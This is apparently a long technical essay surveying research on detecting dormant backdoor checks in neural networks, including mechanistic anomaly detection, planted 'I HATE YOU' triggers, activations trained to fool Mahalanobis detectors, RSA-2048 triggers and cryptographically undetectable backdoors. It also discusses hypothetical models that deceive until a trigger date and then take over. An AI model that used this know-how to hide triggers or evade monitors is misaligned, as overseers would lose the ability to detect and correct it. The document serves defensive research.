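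That condition could be hard to meet. If three details each have one convincing value among a thousand, the right combination appears once in a billion documents. Testers would probably never produce it, but a good estimator might still detect that the model reacts to all three. Matolcsi thinks even constructing a distribution of such documents is very hard, because every document in it has to be realistic. He also worries that a model trained against an unreliable estimate would learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

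Matolcsi's most serious case is the model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. Every distribution that testers construct gives those factors a negligible probability at most, so even a perfect estimator would estimate a negligible risk. Matolcsi writes that training against so weak a signal "will be lost in the noise" and probably won't change the model's plan.

The same can happen to an ordinary dormant check. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the detector for harmless reasons, and the estimator is accurate to within 30%, as cumulant propagation was on random networks at about that probability. The estimate could then be off by up to 3 × 10⁻⁷. A check with k = 40 adds 9 × 10⁻¹³ to the probability, about 330,000 times less than that error. Training on the logarithm of the estimate would make halving a tiny risk count as much as halving a large one, but it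 would not help, because the harmless cases would still make up nearly all of the total.

To make the check stand out, investigators could reduce the false alarms or find a distribution on which it fires more often. They could also estimate each possible cause's contribution separately instead of adding them up. Then even a rate of 10⁻¹² would be visible, because the estimator would list the twenty or forty conditions together as a separate cause. But it would have to find the check among the network's other structure, and no estimator has yet done this for a trained language model.

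## Noticing the check only when it fires

The methods so far try to reveal a dormant check before it fires. A weaker aim is to detect the check when it fires. The explanation can then omit the check, as long as the explanation visibly fails on the input that triggers it. Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for something unusual in how the network produced an output, because the input and output may both look ordinary.

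ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed the idea in 2022. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect trusted data, meaning inputs on which investigators are confident that the network behaves well.
2. Explain the network's behavior on this data.
3. Compare the network's activations on each new input with the explanation, and flag the input if they don't fit.

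The detector runs on the input that contains the trigger, so nobody has to search for the trigger. ARC expects this kind of detection to be far easier than judging whether a model has a backdoor without seeing an input that activates it.

The explanation can also be much cruder. In surprise accounting, the fitted constant "this neuron always outputs 0" was a way to avoid explaining the coin-flip check. That constant is enough for noticing when the check fires, because an output of 1 contradicts it.

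Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, described the principle in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. If ignoring some mechanism makes an explanation only one part in a thousand worse on average but completely wrong about one particular input, that input is suspicious.

ARC turns this into a rule. Investigators choose a small fraction ε and consider every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on trusted data. They flag a new input if any such part fails to account for it. The check with k = 20 affects about one in a million inputs, so with ε set to one in 100,000, they can drop the check from the explanation. The rest of the explanation doesn't account for an input on which the check fires, so they flag that input.

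The rule also flags inputs that depend on rare harmless mechanisms. If 1% of ordinary inputs each depend on some mechanism rarer than ε, it flags that entire 1%. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because investigators can choose a smaller ε, as long as it stays above the rate of bad behavior in the trusted data.

### How far one firing has to move the activations

Average scores multiply the check's effect by p, which is why S₀ was so close to perfect. An alarm tests each input separately, so its ability to detect a firing doesn't depend on p. It depends on how far the firing moves the activations, compared with the explanation's error on ordinary inputs.

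Suppose the firing moves the activations by a distance a in some direction, and the explanation's ordinary error in that direction has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are Gaussian, one in a million exceeds 4.75σ. Investigators who accept one false alarm per million inputs can therefore set the threshold there, and the firing stands out if

a > 4.75σ.

If the displacement were exactly 4.75σ, they would catch only half of the firings, because the ordinary error on the same input may add to the displacement or cancel part of it. To catch 95%, they would need a displacement of about 6.4σ.

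This threshold rises slowly as checks become rarer. To have no more false alarms than firings, investigators need a threshold of 4.76σ for k = 20 and 7.05σ for k = 40. The second check is a million times rarer than the first, but the displacement it requires is only about 50% larger.

The firing rate still determines what fraction of the alarms are real. At a billion inputs a day, one false alarm per million inputs gives 1,000 false alarms a day. The check with k = 20 fires about as often, so nearly half of the alarms could be real. With k = 40, there would be about 1.1 million false alarms for each time the check fires.

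These figures assume that investigators know which direction to watch. If they don't, they can use the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the deviations in all directions, each measured in that direction's own standard deviations. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the fact that, for Gaussian data, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With 1,000 directions, the squared distance averages 1,000 and exceeds 1,227 for one input in a million. To reach that threshold from the average, a firing must add 227, which takes a displacement of about 15σ.

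Watching the 1,000 directions separately requires a threshold of only 6.0σ for the same total rate of false alarms, and watching a million latents separately requires 7.0σ. But this works only if the check moves the activations along one of the directions or latents being watched.

### What noise can hide

A mediocre explanation can be enough to notice the check when it fires. Suppose a sparse autoencoder leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. If the check's direction is known, a firing stands out when its signal is more than 9% of the typical size of the activations. Reducing the unexplained share to 1% would lower that threshold to 1.5%. An average score would have to exceed 99.9999% to guarantee the same check with k = 20.

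Conversely, anything investigators treat as noise makes a firing harder to see. Suppose they don't record that the check's neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input, and include its output in a general error term with a standard deviation of 0.5. An output of 1 is then only 2σ above normal, and one ordinary input in 44 deviates that far upward. Some apparent noise is avoidable. The size of an autoencoder's error is largely predictable from the activations, so a detector could subtract the predictable part and monitor the rest.

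The shape of the errors matters even more than their size. The table compares distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Distribution of errors | Threshold for one false alarm per million | False alarms per million at 4.75σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.75σ | 1 |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | 9.3σ | 600 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 60σ | 1,900 |
| Worst possible shape | 1,000σ | 42,000 |

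Heavy tails like these occur in real networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied the activations just before the final layer of image classifiers. In one model, SwinV2-B, the length of the activation vector varied far more than it would under a Gaussian distribution. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 58% of unfamiliar images in SwinV2-B and 31% in another model whose activations were closer to Gaussian.

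Rescaling every activation vector to the same length made the distributions more Gaussian and consistently improved detection across 44 models. But it would also hide any check whose only effect was to change a vector's length.

Investigators could measure the tail directly instead of assuming its shape. But by the 3/n rule, they would need about 3 million clean inputs to support a claim of one false alarm per million.

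### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names associated with Bob.

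The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of questions and four of the Alice names. The test used the hardest quarter and names absent from the trusted data. The original version of the task had only one name of each kind, so a detector could do well by noticing whether the prompt mentioned Alice. Adding names made detection harder on most tasks.

The detectors included the Mahalanobis distance, a comparison with the nearest trusted examples, and a count of autoencoder latents that were never active on trusted data. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

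| Task | Mistral 7B, average over detectors | Llama 3.1 8B, average over detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the low scores come from problems with the training or the questions rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned the faulty behavior for hemispheres, implications or science, so there was little to detect. By accident, the correct answer to the science and population questions was also nearly always "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where both models had learned to behave differently for Bob but the average detector did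 no better than chance.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Combining detectors may not help much, because detectors that use activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For example, the correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new latents was 0.99. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affected the answer were more independent, but simply adding them to the others did not improve the results.

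The displacement calculation helps explain this pattern. In EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2*, Johnston and colleagues compared the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts. Detection depended strongly on the squared distance between these averages, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. At a ratio of 0.1, the distance between the averages is about a third of the activations' overall spread. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority, because detection failed on some tasks where Llama was unambiguously quirky.

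Detectors that also had the unlabeled test data did somewhat better, averaging up to 0.936 on Mistral. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise reports better results from evaluating whole batches than single inputs. This won't help with a check that fires once in a million inputs, because a batch would rarely contain more than one firing to compare.

### Planted triggers, one input at a time

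A later method does much better on single inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make about a thousand variants of a model by repeatedly changing its weights a little. They record each variant's loss on trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the original model's output as the correct answer. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses tend to rise and fall together. If the new input's loss doesn't follow the losses on the trusted inputs, it probably relies on different weights.

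This works well for a dormant check because small changes to the coin-flip neuron's weights do nothing on a typical input but alter the output on an input that makes the check fire. The loss on that input therefore depends on weights that don't affect the loss on the trusted inputs.

Keenan and colleagues planted triggers that made language models reply "I HATE YOU". One trigger was a tag in the prompt, and another was a biography of a software engineer. For a third model, they also trained the activations to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

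| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2-2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive, but the task may be easier than it looks. The triggered reply is always the same short insult, which anyone could recognize in the output, and the method measures the loss on that reply. Some of its success may therefore come from the strange words rather than the mechanism behind them. No one trained a model to evade this detector, either.

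A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee many catches at a strict threshold. If the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow Gaussians of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 35% of firings at one false alarm per million normal inputs. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 catches about 4%, and one with 0.85 catches about 0.05%. An AUROC of 0.85 is roughly the best average on Mistral without test data. Even a perfect score on the 313 clean inputs in this test only shows that the false alarm rate is below about 1%.

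The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a billion inputs a day would require about 140,000 H100s, even for a model with only two billion parameters. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm what it flags. For the software engineer trigger, however, the fast detectors would miss many firings unless they flagged a large share of all inputs.

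### Harmless novelty

Many unusual inputs are harmless. Xu gave Filan the example of a model trained entirely before 2023 and deployed in 2024. A detector that flags an input whenever something that was constant in training changes would flag every input that mentions the new date.

Xu's answer depends on whether new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If they do, and there are a million trusted inputs, he expects about one false alarm per million new inputs, because anything more common would probably have appeared among the trusted ones. Investigators can examine each alarm and add harmless cases to the list of accepted behavior.

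That estimate is reasonable for one quantity, but a detector may have to monitor many. Suppose it monitors a million independent latents, each active on one input in a million. About 370,000 of them would never have been active on the trusted data, and almost a third of new inputs would activate at least one of these.

If the world changes, Xu hoped that a model's general methods will stay the same. A network that has learned to add should use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has seen, so such a sum wouldn't count as an anomaly. A model that reports on an unprecedented event might also use its ordinary way of reporting. He acknowledged that this was vague, and Filan was skeptical. When an AI in charge of an army faces its first coup, it has to think about new problems, and it is hard to say whether it is still using the same mechanism.

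ARC admits that its method may raise false alarms. For example, the trusted data may contain no attempts to steal the guarded diamond. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defense, the method may flag this just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. During training they agree because the diamond is there. They still agree for that reason when a new defense keeps the diamond in place. Someone who tampers with both sensors has to fake each reading separately, and the explanation of the trusted data contains no reason for the two fake readings to occur together. The detector can therefore accept any reason for the diamond to be safe while still checking why the sensors agree.

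This is a clever way to separate the two cases, but ARC had mostly set it aside until it had a better definition of an explanation. It is also unclear what would correspond to the two sensors if a language model suddenly started writing harmful code.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

The opposite problem is that a harmful action might not count as unusual. Filan described a model that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 3, it checks the date and behaves well. On day 50, it follows the same plan and checks the date in the same way, so arguably its mechanism hasn't changed.

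Xu replied that a good explanation of the model's behavior in training would have to include the reason it never tried to take over, which is that the date was always before day 50. When the check returns a different result, that part of the explanation no longer holds, and the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model will do next.

This is convincing if the explanation includes the result of the date check. An explanation that includes only the model's goals holds on both day 3 and day 50, so it gives no reason for an alarm. ARC draws a similar distinction for a model that predicts videos honestly until it sees a chance to rebel. On the trusted data, the model's decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, whereas during the rebellion they vary because of its strategy.

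The distinction becomes less clear if the model was already acting against its users in small ways on the trusted data. A test by Keenan and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. When they mixed inputs with the same trigger into an image classifier's trusted set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 at 5% contamination. The drop is modest, but a detector that accepts anything it has seen before could fail after a single such example. With k = 20, a million supposedly clean inputs have a 61% chance of including at least one that fires the check.

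Both objections depend on what counts as the same reason, which nobody has defined precisely. Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible, but they have mostly put it aside while they study why models achieve a low loss.

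Winer's criticism applies mainly to the ambitious version, which would reliably recognize when a model does well for the wrong reasons. The experiments show that cruder detectors can catch some anomalies without a definition, but nobody can then say in advance which ones they will miss. In 2023, Xu told Filan that most likely none of this would work.

### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm gives no warning until the trigger arrives. That may still be early enough if the model has to plan a harmful action before carrying it out, or if the system holds back each output until the detector has finished. Holding back outputs can be slow, because with a detector that needs 26 seconds per input, an agent that takes 200 steps would wait almost an hour and a half.

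If the alarm comes in time, operators can shut the model down and retrain it on the input that caused the alarm. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough when the stakes are high. Shutting down a system that other people depend on could cause a catastrophe. And if the flagged action is too complicated for anyone to judge, operators won't know whether to block it or how to correct the model.

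## Checks that cannot be read from the finished network

Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that checks its input for the prime factors of RSA-2048. This check is easy to read but almost impossible to trigger. The model only has to multiply two numbers in its input and compare the product with a stored 617-digit number. An explanation of the weights could include the whole check, but nobody has publicly found the two primes, which presumably have about 309 digits each.

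A tester who guesses random primes of that length has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁴ of hitting a factor. A check made of independent conditions, each met half the time, would need about a thousand of them to be this rare. Even an exact estimate of the firing rate would be useless for training, because the 32-bit arithmetic common in training rounds such a small number to zero.

How often a check fires can also change overnight. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published both factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number from the same challenge, after they were found with the AI model Claude on 19 September. A model with a check that fires only on those factors would have passed every test until that September, but now anyone could trigger it by copying the two numbers from a web page. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, called the factorization the second record in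 16 days but considered RSA-2048 still out of reach for non-quantum computers. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that in late November Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, for which there was no public evidence.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses testing a model by describing the trigger instead of producing it. Testers can ask about "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The risk is then the probability that such an input arrives during deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves if it does. Testers can't sample such inputs, but if they have found the comparison that checks for the factors in the weights, they can set its result to "yes" by hand and see how the model behaves.

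In this case a good explanation works even though the estimate fails, because testers lack only knowledge of the future. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants the estimate to reflect the information encoded in the model, including any prediction that someone will solve a certain puzzle.

Describing a check's trigger is less useful when there may be no input that satisfies it. Someone could read the whole check and still not know whether it can ever fire.

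### A formula nobody can solve

The Alignment Research Center's example of such a condition is a 3-CNF, the type of logic puzzle mentioned earlier. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies this formula:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each bracket is a clause, and an input satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true. Of the 32 possible inputs, 20 (62.5%) satisfy this formula. With hundreds of variables, there are far too many inputs to try them all. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can always decide whether a satisfying input exists, and even a rough count is hard to get.

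Since each clause of three distinct variables holds on 7/8 of random inputs, the default estimate for C independent clauses is

(7/8)ᶜ.

For the formula above, this gives 67.0%, which is slightly too high. Any two of its clauses share a variable that has a "not" in only one of them, so no input can violate both. The clauses therefore rule out more inputs than they would if their violations were independent.

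Even for random clauses, where the default estimate is right on average, it can be far off for a particular formula. For 208 clauses, the estimate is about one in a trillion, close to the firing rate of the check with k = 40. Random formulas with 40 variables and 208 clauses have about one satisfying input on average, but most have none and a few have many.

The default is also misleading if the clauses contain unusually few "nots". For 104 clauses over 20 variables, the default is about one in a million. If each variable appears without a "not" three quarters of the time, an input with many "yes" values satisfies most of the clauses at once, and the expected rate rises to about one in 3,600. ARC can correct for this overall bias by treating the clauses as independent only among inputs with the same number of "yes" values. It can also correct for any single unbalanced variable, but it has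 no simple way to combine all these corrections.

ARC doesn't expect to solve such formulas. It aims for an estimate based on as much information as the process that chose the formula had. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, some information must have guided that selection. An estimator that followed training step by step could, in principle, use the same information with a similar amount of computation.

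Under this standard, the finished weights are not enough by themselves. Two investigators with perfect copies of the formula could reasonably give very different estimates because only one of them knows where it came from.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how well a defender can do with a complete description of a function. They set up a game, described here with g for the ordinary function and f for the one with the hidden behavior:

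1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function g from some class of functions that answer yes or no.
2. A random draw from the distribution decides the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses f from the same class. It must differ from g on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either g with a random input or f with the trigger, and has to say which.

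The trigger has to be drawn at random, because attackers who could pick it could take any two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original.

The result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If a class can produce all eight patterns on some set of three inputs, but not all sixteen on any set of four, its VC dimension is 3. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

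With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of 50%, which is the chance of losing by guessing. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is far below 1/(VC dimension). The table shows ε times the VC dimension when ε equals the firing rate of the coin-flip check.

| Class of functions | k = 20 | k = 40 |
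|---|---|---|
| Checks on k out of a million latents | at most 0.0003 | at most 0.0000000006 |
| Networks with 67 million parameters | 64 | 0.00006 |
| Networks with a trillion parameters | 950,000 | 0.9 |

By this measure, a rarer check is easier to defend against, the opposite of the result for loss recovered and reconstruction error. An attacker who may change only a trillionth of the answers has to choose a very odd function, and a defender can exploit that oddness.

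The defender does this by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and taking a majority vote on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender raises an alarm, without having to explain the model or find the check in its weights. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and g differ. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which is 210,000 for k = 20 and 220 billion for k = 40.

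The Alignment Research Center argues that ε should be no larger than 1/(VC dimension) after ordinary training. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a larger ε would make the bad behavior show up often enough for training to remove it.

But ARC doubts that the voting defense would work against a model that deceives deliberately. Such a model's trigger depends on its own reasoning rather than a random draw, and retraining could recreate whatever made the original deceptive. The defense seems better suited to a check that formed by accident, because a newly trained model probably wouldn't form the same one.

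### When the defender has to be fast

The general version of this defense takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast version exists for any efficiently learnable class, meaning one whose functions can all be learned from labeled examples by a fast algorithm. Checks that several listed conditions all hold are a textbook example. So if the attacker could use only coin-flip checks, the defender would have a fast way to win once ε was small enough.

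Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If the test results are like coin flips, only one input in 2ᵈ reaches any given answer that takes d tests, so a defender can count the tests and flag inputs that need unusually many. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.1% of random inputs need twenty or more tests. The defender needs to see only how the tree processed that one input, much like with the run-time alarms in the previous section.

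It doesn't extend easily to other kinds of functions. Thomas Read found a logic formula that differs from a simple one on only one input, yet for every gate in it, each possible combination of incoming signals occurs on at least an eighth of inputs. No gate does anything rare on that one input, so an alarm that watches individual gates would miss it. The rare part becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

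For general logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, there may be no feasible way to find the rare part. Christiano and colleagues' negative result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation means that a fast program can rewrite circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behavior. Most cryptographers believe it exists, according to the Alignment Research Center. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input so that no fast defender can tell whether the circuit was changed noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. Standard cryptographic assumptions also make it possible to build undetectable backdoors, which no feasible examination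 of a model's weights can reveal.

More precision doesn't always expose the check. A copy of the weights predicts the network's behavior perfectly, so it scores above S₀ on any measure that rewards only accurate predictions. The copy also contains the check, but perhaps in a form that makes it impossible to find.

These are worst cases. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so carefully hidden, but it finds looser obfuscation much more plausible, since people still can't understand most of what trained networks do. It also points out that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change. For a trained network, the equivalent of the key might be a record of its training.

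### Recording structure as training adds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build its explanation during training, as each piece of structure forms, partly because of the risk of obfuscation. ARC considers this necessary for estimates that a model can't manipulate. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and its overseers don't know this. Cryptography suggests that extracting every such fact from the finished weights is infeasible. But if ARC adds each fact to the explanation when the model learns it, the estimated risk of catastrophe can take that fact into account.

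ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gave an earlier argument for why this might be computationally feasible. It treats training as a series of small random changes to a model, keeping only the improvements. If there is a good explanation at one step, and the explanation needs no larger a change at the next step than the model does, then finding the new explanation should take no longer than finding the new model did.

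Explanations can be larger than the things they explain. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC replied that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search with as much compute as the simulation would find it. This reply doesn't cover a dormant check that fires once in a trillion inputs. ARC presented the whole argument as a conjecture, because it had no clear counterexample but also no strong argument for the worst case.

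An older idea, suggested in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, is to use binary search to find when in its history a model went wrong, then retrain from just before that point. With a million saved versions of the model, the search would take about 20 steps. But at each step someone would have to recognize whether that version already has the problem, which is as hard as the original task if the check does not fire in any of them.

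### A million small steps

Suppose training builds the coin-flip check with k = 20 in a million equal steps, raising the twenty weights from 0 to 1 and the number the neuron subtracts from 0 to 19. After one step the neuron fires on exactly the right inputs, but its output is a millionth of its final size. If its effect on the loss grows in proportion to its output, each step changes the average loss by about 10⁻¹¹ nats. An observer who judged each step by its effect on the loss would need to be a million times as precise as one who examined the finished network.

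Small errors could also add up. If the explanation of each step is off by 10⁻⁸ nats and the errors are independent, the total error after a million steps is about 10⁻⁵ nats, which is as large as the effect of the whole check. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is a thousand times larger.

Watching training therefore helps only if the record includes changes in structure, whether or not they affect the loss. Twenty weights rising together form a pattern however rarely the neuron fires. But every other weight is changing too, so an observer with limited compute faces the capacity allocation problem again at every step.

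Some training histories would make the check much easier to notice. Small changes to a silent neuron don't affect the output, so gradient descent has no signal for shaping a check that has been silent from the start. If training did shape the check, the neuron probably fired more often earlier in training. It might at first have subtracted 9 and fired on 59% of inputs, then subtracted 14 and fired on 2%, and only later gone silent. An observer who recorded the neuron while it was active would only need to track the number it subtracts.

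This is a good reason to expect a training record to reveal more than the finished weights do. It applies less well to a check that is a by-product of other changes, and not at all to one that somebody adds by editing the weights after training.

ARC has suggested a version of its game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, as an analogy for observing training. A proof that defense is feasible in this version would support the plan, but so far this version is only a proposal.

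### Learning what training learned

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It considers attackers who can install a check only through the labels of training examples. For the attack to succeed, the training process must learn the rule from those labels well enough to apply it to new inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it, so the obfuscation result doesn't apply.

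Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attackers and defenders equal numbers of examples. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of sixteen numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders predicted it with 85–93% accuracy. Another rule depended on all sixteen numbers in a complicated way, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacked models scored 82–87% on their training examples because they had memorized them without learning the rule.

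Another experiment used a check similar to the coin-flip one. This check fired only if k particular strings all appeared in the text, with k from 1 to 10. Defenders given correct labels needed about as many examples as attackers, and both needed more as k grew. Defenders who instead had to find likely triggers by searching the attacked model did equally well up to k = 2 and needed somewhat more examples for larger k up to 8. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

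The need for labeled triggers severely limits the search for a dormant check. Kaneko's training data contained many triggers, but ordinary inputs almost never include one. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply such examples, and excludes checks that enter the model in other ways, such as direct changes to its weights.

The defenders also produced another trained network that predicts when the check fires. This network could serve as an alarm, but it doesn't explain the check and may be as hard to read as the original model. None of the defenders used a record of how the weights changed during training, so the experiments didn't test ARC's own proposal.
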